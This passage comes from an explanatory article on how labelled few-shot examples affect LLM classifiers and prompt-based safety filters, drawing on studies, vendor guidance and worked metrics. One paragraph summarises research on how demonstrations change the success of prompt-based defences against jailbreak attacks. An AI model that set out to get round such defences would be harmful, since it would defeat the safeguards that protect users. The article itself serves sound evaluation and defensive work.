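| Gemma 2, 9B | 66.7 → 69.5 | 48.2 → 52.3 | 48.5 → 57.6 |

All nine scores went up, though accuracy on the descriptions stayed close to 50% for every model. Using similar examples instead of random ones raised GPT-4o's F1 on the reviews to 74.0. Part of that improvement came from the labels. For a deceptive review, about seven of the ten most similar examples were also deceptive, so majority-label bias pushed the model towards the right answer. When Miah and colleagues used equal numbers of each label, F1 fell to 71.2.

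A curve like GPT-4o's is a reason to use fewer examples, but not to remove them all. A decline is not inevitable, since GPT-5-chat improved on two hate-speech tasks with 48 examples.

### A sharp loss after two examples

*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) reports much larger losses, starting with fewer examples, in a test where five models classified 200 news articles as World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology. The table shows macro-F1 by number of examples.

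| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

Llama 3.3 70B had the best score of all without examples, but its score fell by 0.27 with two. Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.34 with two examples and lost nearly all of that gain with eight. The gains for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini could be due to chance. Dwivedi and Soni estimate that confirming a gain of about 0.04 would take at least 700 articles.

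The drop in Llama 3.3's score is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of articles. The score's 95% confidence interval was 0.86 to 0.94 without examples and 0.57 to 0.69 with two. But these intervals don't account for the choice of examples, and the study used one fixed set for each prompt length. In Nghiem and colleagues' tests, changing the set of examples moved GPT-5-chat's score by as much as 0.22.

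Dwivedi and Soni also sorted the examples by class, so recency bias may explain part of the loss. They tried no other order, so we don't know how much.

Prompts with one, two or three examples also left out at least one of the four topics. Liu found that models rarely use a label that is missing from the examples, and Llama 3.3 partly recovered with five and eight examples, when there was room for every topic. But missing labels can't be the whole explanation. With two examples, at least two topics had no example. A model that never used those labels would have an F1 of zero on both topics, so its macro-F1 could not exceed 0.5, but Llama 3.3 scored 0.635. Gemini had its best result with two examples.

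### Unreadable answers that look like bad judgment

Dwivedi and Soni at first measured much larger losses. The program that read Llama 3.3's replies often failed to find a label and counted those replies as errors. The table shows how much the scores changed after they replaced the program.

| Examples | Unreadable, first program | F1, first program | F1, corrected program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 0.796 | 0.907 |
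| 1 | 40.0% | 0.542 | 0.757 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 0.366 | 0.635 |
| 3 | 75.0% | 0.304 | 0.715 |
| 5 | 76.0% | 0.256 | 0.785 |
| 8 | 51.5% | 0.513 | 0.781 |

With five examples, the first program measured a loss of 0.54 and the corrected one measured 0.12, so most of the apparent loss came from the first program misreading the replies.

The corrected scores may still contain errors in how replies were read. To illustrate the original error, Dwivedi and Soni give a reply in which the model explains its choice before naming the topic. But their first program, as printed in the paper, searches the whole reply for a label and would have found this one. The sample reply is also longer than the 20 tokens they allowed. The corrected program takes the first label word in the reply as the answer, so, like Yue's program, it can count an ordinary word such as "business" as a verdict. If examples made the replies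 longer, they also made this error more likely.

Errors in extracting answers can also make examples look more helpful than they are. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems. Standard testing software took the last number in each reply as the answer. Without examples, models often put the answer in a box, as the prompt requested, and the software marked some correct answers wrong. Worked examples seemed to help because they led to replies that the software could read. When Cheng and colleagues scored the number in the box instead, the zero-shot prompt did best.

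Llama 3.1 8B's jump from 0.525 to 0.865 with one news example may have a similar cause. Dwivedi and Soni believe the model could already recognise the topics but needed an example to learn the form of the answer. This gain is useful to a developer, but a fixed output schema might achieve it without examples.

With demonstrations, a safety filter's measured accuracy can also depend on how the developer counts replies that contain no usable label. Suppose a filter reads 100 texts, 20 of them unsafe, and judges 88 correctly without demonstrations. With demonstrations, it gives 80 readable labels, of which 72 are correct. The other 20 replies, to 5 unsafe and 15 safe texts, contain no usable label.

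| Treatment of unreadable replies | Accuracy with demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 90% |
| Count them as wrong | 72% |
| Count them as "safe" | 87% |
| Count them as "unsafe" | 77% |

If all 20 had been correct, accuracy would have been 92%. The true figure could be anywhere from 72% to 92%, so this test cannot show whether the model's judgment got better or worse. It would be fairer to compare the two prompts only on texts that received a readable label under both. But those texts may not be typical, since a model is more likely to refuse when a text is very harmful.

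It therefore makes sense to report unreadable replies separately for safe and unsafe texts, and to distinguish refusals, replies cut off by a length limit, and verdicts in the wrong words, because each has a different remedy. A higher limit fixes the cut-off replies, while a refusal may come from the demonstrations, which add more harmful text to the prompt. Dwivedi and Soni recommend publishing the share of unreadable replies next to every F1 score and keeping some raw replies for checking.

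### Length, distraction and imitation

Researchers have suggested that extra examples hurt because they make the prompt longer, draw the model's attention away from the instruction, or lead it to imitate their style. The studies of requirements, lies and news did not test any of these explanations separately.

Length alone does not explain well why Llama 3.1 8B's performance collapsed with eight news items. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that the prompt exceeded what the model could handle, but eight short articles use a tiny part of the 128,000 tokens it can read. Tang and colleagues found that the same model did best with 10 to 20 examples. They propose that a model needs about 8 billion parameters to make good use of examples, though Mistral, with 7 billion, kept improving on PURE.

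Cheng and colleagues came closest to testing length and content separately. They replaced half or all of the words in worked maths solutions with "XXX", which removed information but kept the prompt long. In most settings, three Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters did about as well with the masked solutions as with the intact ones. The intact solutions had done no better than the zero-shot prompt, so the models seem to have largely ignored the examples.

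Maps of the 7-billion-parameter model's attention support this. While writing its answer, the model attended little to the examples and much more to the instruction and the question. This is evidence that examples don't distract the model from the instruction, but only in maths. Wang, Li and colleagues found that when older models classified texts, information from the examples reached the answer through the label words, so examples may well compete with the instruction in classification.

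Examples can also change many answers while barely changing the score. Llama 3.1 8B was almost equally accurate on GSM8K with no examples and with eight. With the examples, it solved 92 problems it had missed without them, but missed 91 it had solved. It missed another 91 both times. In Krishna Kumar's hate-speech test, examples likewise spoiled about as many verdicts as they corrected.

The evidence on whether models imitate their examples is mixed. Cheng and colleagues suspect that one model, Ministral 8B, copied the simplified reasoning in the worked solutions. Llama 3.3 seems not to have copied the format of its examples with the news articles. Every example ended in a bare label, but the share of replies that the first program could not read rose from 19.5% to 76% with five examples. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that a few examples led the model to reason about them at length, and that more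 examples partly restored the short format. They leave testing this to future work.

A developer could separate some of these causes by replacing the demonstrations with neutral text of the same length. If accuracy falls just as far, length is probably the cause. The developer could also keep the labels but mask the sample texts, which would show how much of the loss comes from the labels and layout.

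### Models that reason before answering

Advice against examples is most common for reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained a model to think at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. According to the blog post *Prompting Reasoning Models Differently* (tianpan.co, 2026), DeepSeek found that the usual worked examples made its reasoning models perform worse, and it evaluated them without examples.

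The Qwen2.5 models that Cheng and colleagues tested were ordinary instruction-tuned models prompted to think step by step, although the post also cites this work as evidence about reasoning models. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1 only to write some of the worked solutions.

Other results for DeepSeek's models point towards using one example. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) tested several sizes of R1 on AIME24, a set of hard competition problems, with up to five worked solutions. The versions with 1.5, 14 and 32 billion parameters did best with one, and adding a second or third often lowered accuracy. For the 32-billion version, one example raised accuracy by 467% over asking the question directly. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the baseline must have been below 18%, so I wonder whether the example improved the mathematics or the form of the answer. The worked solutions also differ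 from moderation examples, which usually show only a verdict and not a method.

OpenAI's advice has changed with its models. Its *Reasoning best practices*, written for o3 and o4-mini, recommends starting without examples and adding a few only if the output has more complex requirements. It warns that examples which don't closely match the instructions may produce poor results. This mismatch can easily occur in a moderation prompt, such as when a developer tightens the policy but keeps examples labelled under the old one.

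For a later generation of models, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends cutting repeated instructions and examples, and keeping examples that express a product requirement or correct a measured weakness. In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests, leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15%. Those tests used coding agents, and the advice also covers instructions and tool descriptions, so the figure is weak evidence of how examples affect a safety filter.

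OpenAI's guide to its current models, *Using GPT-6.2*, gives no advice about labelled examples. It does tell developers not to request token probabilities, which rules out the bias corrections that depend on them.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, is more favourable towards examples. It says that a few well-made examples improve accuracy and consistency. It recommends examples that resemble the real task, include edge cases, and vary enough that the model doesn't pick up an unintended pattern. It also recommends marking where each example begins and ends, so that the model can distinguish it from the instructions.

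The two companies' advice conflicts less than it first appears. Anthropic stresses the value of examples for controlling format, tone and structure, and OpenAI also allows them when the output has special requirements. Neither company's advice measures how well these models judge harm, and none of the shot-count curves above includes GPT-6.2 or a current Claude model.

For classification, Anthropic recommends restricting the output to a list of valid labels, which does not require examples. A reasoning model can still fail to return a verdict, because Anthropic's limit on output length covers the model's thinking as well as its answer. Even a limit much longer than the word "unsafe" could run out before the model writes it. The interface reports when the model has reached the limit, so the filter can send the text for another check instead of treating the missing verdict as "safe".

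## What this means for safety filters built from prompts

Suppliers of models for prompt-based safety filters often suggest adding labelled examples to the written policy. Whether these help depends on the model, the policy and the examples, so developers have to test them.

### What suppliers say about examples

gpt-oss-safeguard is the public version of a method that OpenAI developed for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool to apply written policies by rewarding it for reaching the same verdicts as human experts. Reasoning about every text is expensive, and in some launches it has taken up to 16% of the total computing power. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the texts they pick out to Safety Reasoner. Better examples in the reasoning model's prompt can't recover a harmful text that the classifiers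 let through.

OpenAI publishes a prompting guide alongside gpt-oss-safeguard, and in March 2026 it released ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts. The tutorial *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard* recommends a policy of 400 to 600 tokens with four to six short labelled examples. Innocent (2026), in *How to Use the GPT-OSS-Safeguard API*, gives the same number of examples and suggests using borderline cases.

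Borderline examples give the model more information about a policy than obvious ones do, although it may infer the wrong rule from them. Six examples also can't cover ten kinds of harm. This matters if the filter has to name the kind of harm, because models rarely use labels that are missing from the examples. No study discussed here compares gpt-oss-safeguard with and without examples.

AWS's *Content moderation*, a guide to prompting Amazon's Nova models, tells developers that more examples can improve accuracy, but gives no scores. Its one completed prompt has a single example, bomb-making instructions labelled as a violation. The text to be judged also explains how to make a bomb, so a model that just repeated the example's label would be right. With ordinary posts, the single label could push the filter towards calling them violations. Adding a harmless text on the same subject, such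 as a news report about a bombing, would balance the prompt.

Two other AWS recommendations affect the verdict. The guide advises developers to switch reasoning off, and its structured prompts ask for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation cannot improve the verdict. It also recommends a temperature of 0.7, at which the model sometimes picks the less probable answer. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.40, the model would answer "Yes" about 64% of the time and "No" about 36%. A developer who ran the same text once without examples and once with them could mistake this random variation for an effect of the examples.

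An early test of adding examples to a guard model's prompt gave an encouraging result. In 2023, Inan and colleagues adapted Llama Guard to the policy behind OpenAI's moderation set of 1,680 labelled texts. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model ranks harmful texts above harmless ones.

| Prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard's own policy | 0.837 |
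| OpenAI's categories | 0.847 |
| Category descriptions and 2 to 4 examples for each | 0.872 |

OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.856. The prompt with examples may also have been the first to describe the categories, so the last gain of 0.025 may not come from the examples alone. The score does not depend on a cut-off, so Llama Guard could still have made more mistakes at the usual cut-off of 0.5.

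### How well models apply a written policy

Examples supplement a policy, so they matter most where a model applies the policy badly. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal test in which models judged each text under several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if it was right for every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, gpt-5-thinking 43.2% and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these scores. For example, if there were five policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score about 47%.

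In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) asked models to list every rule broken in a conversation between a user and a chatbot. They used AI models to write 1,000 conversations and three policies for each. The simplest policies had about 16 independent rules. The intermediate policies added exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The hardest had about 33 rules and used fictional concepts that only the prompt explained. The table gives the percentage of conversations for which a model listed exactly the right rules.

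| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions | Fictional concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

A model is less likely to get every rule right on a longer list, even if it judges each rule equally well. With 96% accuracy per rule and independent errors, it would get all 16 rules right 52% of the time, all 29 right 31% and all 33 right 26%. The longer list alone could therefore explain GPT-5.5's drop when the policy had exceptions, but not its drop to 12.9% with fictional concepts.

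gpt-oss-safeguard's collapse to 2.0% had another cause. It reached 42.3% on the same policies when Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule at a time and organised the relevant parts of the policy for it. The model could evidently apply many of the rules but could not work through the whole policy at once.

Models often reacted to keywords regardless of who had said them or why. GPT-5.5 sometimes classed statements that the chatbot had quoted or denied as endorsements. Models also often applied a policy exception because of a single phrase, although the rest of the conversation ruled it out. A labelled example of a quoted threat might help with such errors, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare prompts with and without examples. They also left refusals out of the scores. GPT-5.5 refused in 7.9% of cases, and a working filter would need a way to handle those texts.

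### The order of the rules

The order of a policy's rules can affect the verdict, as the order of examples can. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) gave four models the same rules in different orders. The table shows accuracy in percent and the share of texts whose verdict stayed the same.

| Model | Original order | Other orders | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.65 | 74.23 | 86.7 |
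| Qwen3-4B | 75.60 | 72.83 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 77.25 | 77.68 | 89.1 |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.70 | 67.07 | 65.7 |

When the order changed, DynaGuard, a guard model trained to accept new policies, changed fewer verdicts than Qwen3-4B did without reasoning. But it lost more accuracy, so most of its changes must have been from right to wrong. GuardReasoner became more accurate after the reordering. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B's accuracy barely moved, although reordering still changed its verdicts on about 11% of the texts.

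Rules have no "safe" or "unsafe" label attached, so a tendency to repeat the latest label cannot explain these changes, and mixing the order of safe and unsafe examples would not prevent them. When comparing sets of examples, a developer should keep the rules in the same order. Otherwise, the effect of rule order cannot be separated from the effect of the examples.

Another test in the same paper removed only the rule that an unsafe text had broken, which should have made the text safe. DynaGuard changed its verdict to "safe" in 36% of cases, compared with 64% for Qwen3-4B and 82% for Qwen3-4B with reasoning. Some of the remaining "unsafe" verdicts may have been correct because another rule covered the same text, but that doesn't explain why DynaGuard did so much worse than a general model half its size.

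Some practitioners order rules deliberately. Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, compare a policy to a series of sieves, in which a text tends to end up in the first category it fits. They suggest starting with the most common category, usually permitted content, and moving a category up if missing it would have especially serious consequences. They say this biases the model towards that category. Willner led the trust and safety team at OpenAI, and Chakrabarti led the civic integrity team at Facebook. Their advice draws on experience and experiments, but they publish no measurements.

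### A million texts a day

Suppose a filter screens a million texts a day, of which 0.1% are harmful. The developer tries two sets of examples, A and B. The table compares the results, using invented numbers.

| | No examples | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.18% | 0.9% |
| Harmful texts caught | 800 | 600 | 600 |
| Harmful texts missed | 200 | 400 | 400 |
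| Harmless texts flagged | 9,990 | 1,798 | 8,991 |
| Precision | 7.4% | 25.0% | 6.3% |
| Accuracy | 98.98% | 99.78% | 99.06% |

With either set, the filter misses twice as many harmful texts as before, yet its accuracy goes up. The reason is that harmless texts dominate the calculation:

accuracy = 0.001 × recall + 0.999 × (1 − false positive rate)

Set B lowers recall by 20 percentage points, but this reduces accuracy by only 0.02 points. It also lowers the false positive rate by 0.1 points, which adds 0.10 points of accuracy, so overall accuracy rises. A filter that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate, better than any filter in the table.

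On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, the lost recall would show up as a drop in accuracy from 89.5% to 79.9% with set A and to 79.6% with set B. These two scores are almost the same, so they would not show that the developer can repair only one of the losses by changing the cut-off.

Two measures from signal detection theory show that difference: d′ measures how well the filter separates harmful from harmless texts, and c measures how high its threshold for flagging is. Without examples, d′ is 3.17 and c is 0.74. With set A, d′ is 3.16 and c is 1.33, so the examples raised the threshold and left the separation almost unchanged. Lowering the threshold would nearly restore the original results. With set B, d′ falls to 2.62. If the scores for harmful and harmless texts form bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless texts would catch only about 62%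 of harmful ones. To catch 80% again, the filter would have to flag about 38,000 harmless texts a day instead of 9,990.

A developer might still prefer the results with set A. If a moderator needs 30 seconds to check each flagged text, the original filter creates about 90 hours of work a day, and set A cuts that to 20. Whether this justifies missing another 200 harmful texts depends on how serious the harm is. But raising the cut-off of the original filter would give nearly the same trade-off without any examples.

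### Threshold or discrimination?

Gupta and Tanwisuth separated the two effects in this way for system prompts. They calculated d′ and c for every combination of model, prompt type and level of detail, then estimated how much of the variation each factor explained after allowing for the other two. Prompt type explained 29% of the remaining variation in c but only 8% in d′. Level of detail explained 19% in c and 1% in d′. The choice of model explained 91% of the remaining variation in d′.

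If classification works the same way, changing the model is a more promising way to improve discrimination than rewriting the prompt. The experiment counted refusals rather than verdicts on texts, so classification may work differently. Prompts also had some effect on d′, which averaged 2.46 when the prompts stressed answering and 2.25 when they stressed evidence.

Small tests can't detect differences of that size. The formula for d′ breaks down when a filter catches all the unsafe texts or flags none of the safe ones, so Gupta and Tanwisuth adjusted both rates:

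H = (unsafe texts flagged + 0.5) / (unsafe texts + 1)

FA = (safe texts flagged + 0.5) / (safe texts + 1)

On a test with 15 unsafe texts, a filter that catches all of them has an adjusted H of 0.97, and one that misses a single text has 0.91. That one miss lowers d′ by about 0.54, more than twice the difference between the two types of prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth sent only 28 to 30 requests to each of the three proprietary models in their study, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the results for those models are much less certain than the rest.

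Demonstrations can make a chatbot's responses safer or less safe, depending on the system prompt. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested role prompts, which told a model to be something such as a safe assistant, and task prompts, which told it to respond safely. On one set of attacks, adding three demonstrations raised the share of safe responses by up to 4.5 percentage points with role prompts and lowered it by up to 21.2 points with task prompts. Across four datasets, however, the average effect was slightly negative even with role prompts. The models were small, and the study measured the safety of their responses under attack, so it does not show how demonstrations would affect how they classify texts.

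### Testing examples before using them

A useful test needs texts from the service the filter will protect. If 0.1% of texts are harmful, finding 500 harmful ones in random traffic would mean labelling about half a million. Collecting harmful texts separately, for instance from user reports, and taking only the harmless ones from random traffic requires less labelling. The developer can then measure recall on the harmful texts and the false positive rate on the harmless ones, and combine the two using an estimate of how common harmful texts are. The harmful texts should not all be ones the existing filter caught, because the test would then contain few of the kinds that filter misses.

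With 500 harmful texts, a measured recall of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. With 5,000 harmless texts, a measured false positive rate of 1% has a margin of about 0.3 points. The examples in the prompt should not include any of these texts or near copies of them.

The zero-shot prompt should state the policy and answer format as clearly as the developer can make them. Otherwise, the examples may only make up for a vague instruction or an unclear format. The prompts with examples should then use the same wording, rule order, label words and output format. Setting the temperature to zero, where the model allows it, reduces random changes between runs. Developers should count replies without a usable verdict separately for harmful and harmless texts.

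Results from one set of examples are a poor guide to how another will perform, as GPT-5-chat's uneven scores on hate speech showed. A reasonable start would be to test five sets of eight examples, each with four safe and four unsafe texts, in three mixed orders. That makes 15 prompts, plus the zero-shot prompt, and running all 16 on 5,500 texts takes 88,000 calls. The best of the 15 will probably owe some of its lead to luck, so the developer needs to confirm its score on texts that weren't used to choose it. To save money, the developer can choose the prompt on a smaller sample and run only the winner and the zero-shot prompt on the full test.

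Both prompts judge the same texts, and the comparison should make use of that. Suppose that 355 of 500 harmful texts are caught with either prompt, 45 only without examples and 20 only with them. Recall falls from 80% to 75%. If b is the number caught only without examples, g the number caught only with them, and n the total, the change and its standard error are

change = (g − b) / n

standard error = √( b + g − (b − g)² / n ) / n

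This gives a loss of 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 8.1. If the developer treated the two results as coming from different texts, the interval would run from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 10.2, and they might wrongly conclude that the examples had made no difference. The narrower interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of test texts. The spread across the five sets shows roughly how much the choice of examples matters, but five sets are too few for a precise estimate.

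The most informative comparison gives both prompts the same false positive rate. The developer sets each prompt's cut-off to flag at most 1% of one group of harmless texts, then measures recall and the false positive rate on other texts. If recall at that rate is the same with and without the examples, they have probably only shifted the threshold. If recall is lower with the examples, they have made the ranking worse in the range this filter uses. Accuracy at the default cut-off is a poor substitute because it can hide a high false positive rate. The fine-tuned model that Chegini and colleagues tested with reasoning averaged 80.6% accuracy across nine safety datasets but wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe texts. At that rate, a filter checking a million mostly harmless texts a day would raise about 150,000 false alarms.

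This comparison is harder when a model's probabilities are unavailable, because confidence ratings from 0 to 100 may be too coarse for a strict limit on false alarms. If a model gives 3% of harmless texts its highest rating, any cut-off that flags anything will flag at least that 3%, which exceeds a 1% limit. Chegini and colleagues saw this kind of failure with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. With a 1% limit and reasoning switched off, the model caught 10.0% of unsafe texts using its stated confidence, compared with 30.6% using its label probabilities. On several datasets, it caught none using stated confidence. When no usable rating exists, d′ and c can be calculated from the verdicts alone, if there are many harmless and many unsafe texts.

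The whole test needs repeating whenever the model changes, because good example orders and bias corrections don't reliably carry over to a new model. When the policy changes, the examples and test texts also need new labels. Keeping the test texts and the scoring program makes the test easier to repeat.

### Alternatives to fixed examples

A clearer policy is the easiest alternative to labelled examples. Willner and Chakrabarti recommend describing what each category excludes, then what it includes. A hate-speech policy might state that quoting a slur to report abuse is allowed. Such a rule can mark the same boundary as a labelled example without giving the model a "safe" or "unsafe" label to copy, although no study discussed here compares the two. A clearer policy may not help if the model doesn't follow rules that conflict with how it already classifies harm.

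Changing a prompt's wording can sometimes improve how well a model separates safe from unsafe messages, as well as shift its threshold. Chegini and colleagues told QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. With reasoning on, this instruction raised its recall on a set of real chatbot messages from 21.5% to 40.1% at a false positive rate of 1%. A threshold shift alone cannot explain the gain, because the false positive rate was the same.

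For long policies, asking about one rule at a time may help more than adding examples. It greatly raised gpt-oss-safeguard's score on policies with exceptions, but it lowered GPT-5.5's score on independent rules. It also requires a separate call for each rule, so checking a million texts a day against a policy with 29 rules would take 29 million calls a day. A fast classifier that passed on 98% of harmful texts and 5% of harmless ones would leave about 51,000 texts and cut this to 1.5 million calls, but the system could then catch at most 98% of harmful texts.

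Retrieval picks different examples for each text, usually the most similar ones from a labelled collection, to show the model how the policy applies to a close match. In Atil and colleagues' tests, this helped models identify the targeted group but rarely helped them recognise toxicity.

Retrieval also makes threshold shifts harder to correct. When every text gets the same examples, a single cut-off can correct a uniform shift. But retrieval might give a harmless post about immigration five hateful examples and one harmless one, and a post about cooking six harmless ones. The labels would then shift the model's judgments of the two posts in different directions, and no single cut-off could correct both. Retrieving equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples would reduce the problem, but it would also remove useful information when the labels of similar texts help predict the correct label,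 as they did for deceptive hotel reviews.

Fine-tuning makes sense when a service has many labelled texts and a stable policy. For more complex risks, OpenAI suggests considering a specially trained classifier. Starting from a guard model can reduce the number of labels needed. Inan and colleagues found that Llama Guard, fine-tuned on only 20% of a set of chatbot messages, matched an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on the whole set.

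A fine-tuned model may keep applying its old policy after the developer changes the prompt. Inan and colleagues tried to prevent this by varying the policy during training. They sometimes deleted the category that a text had violated and changed its label to "safe", so the model had to check which rules were in force. Li and colleagues trained their guard model, LPG, on 40,000 records in which no list of rules appeared twice. It averaged 84.5% accuracy on policy benchmarks, more than the other guard models they tested that accept new policies. A developer can check whether such training has worked by removing the rule that a text breaks and seeing whether the verdict changes.
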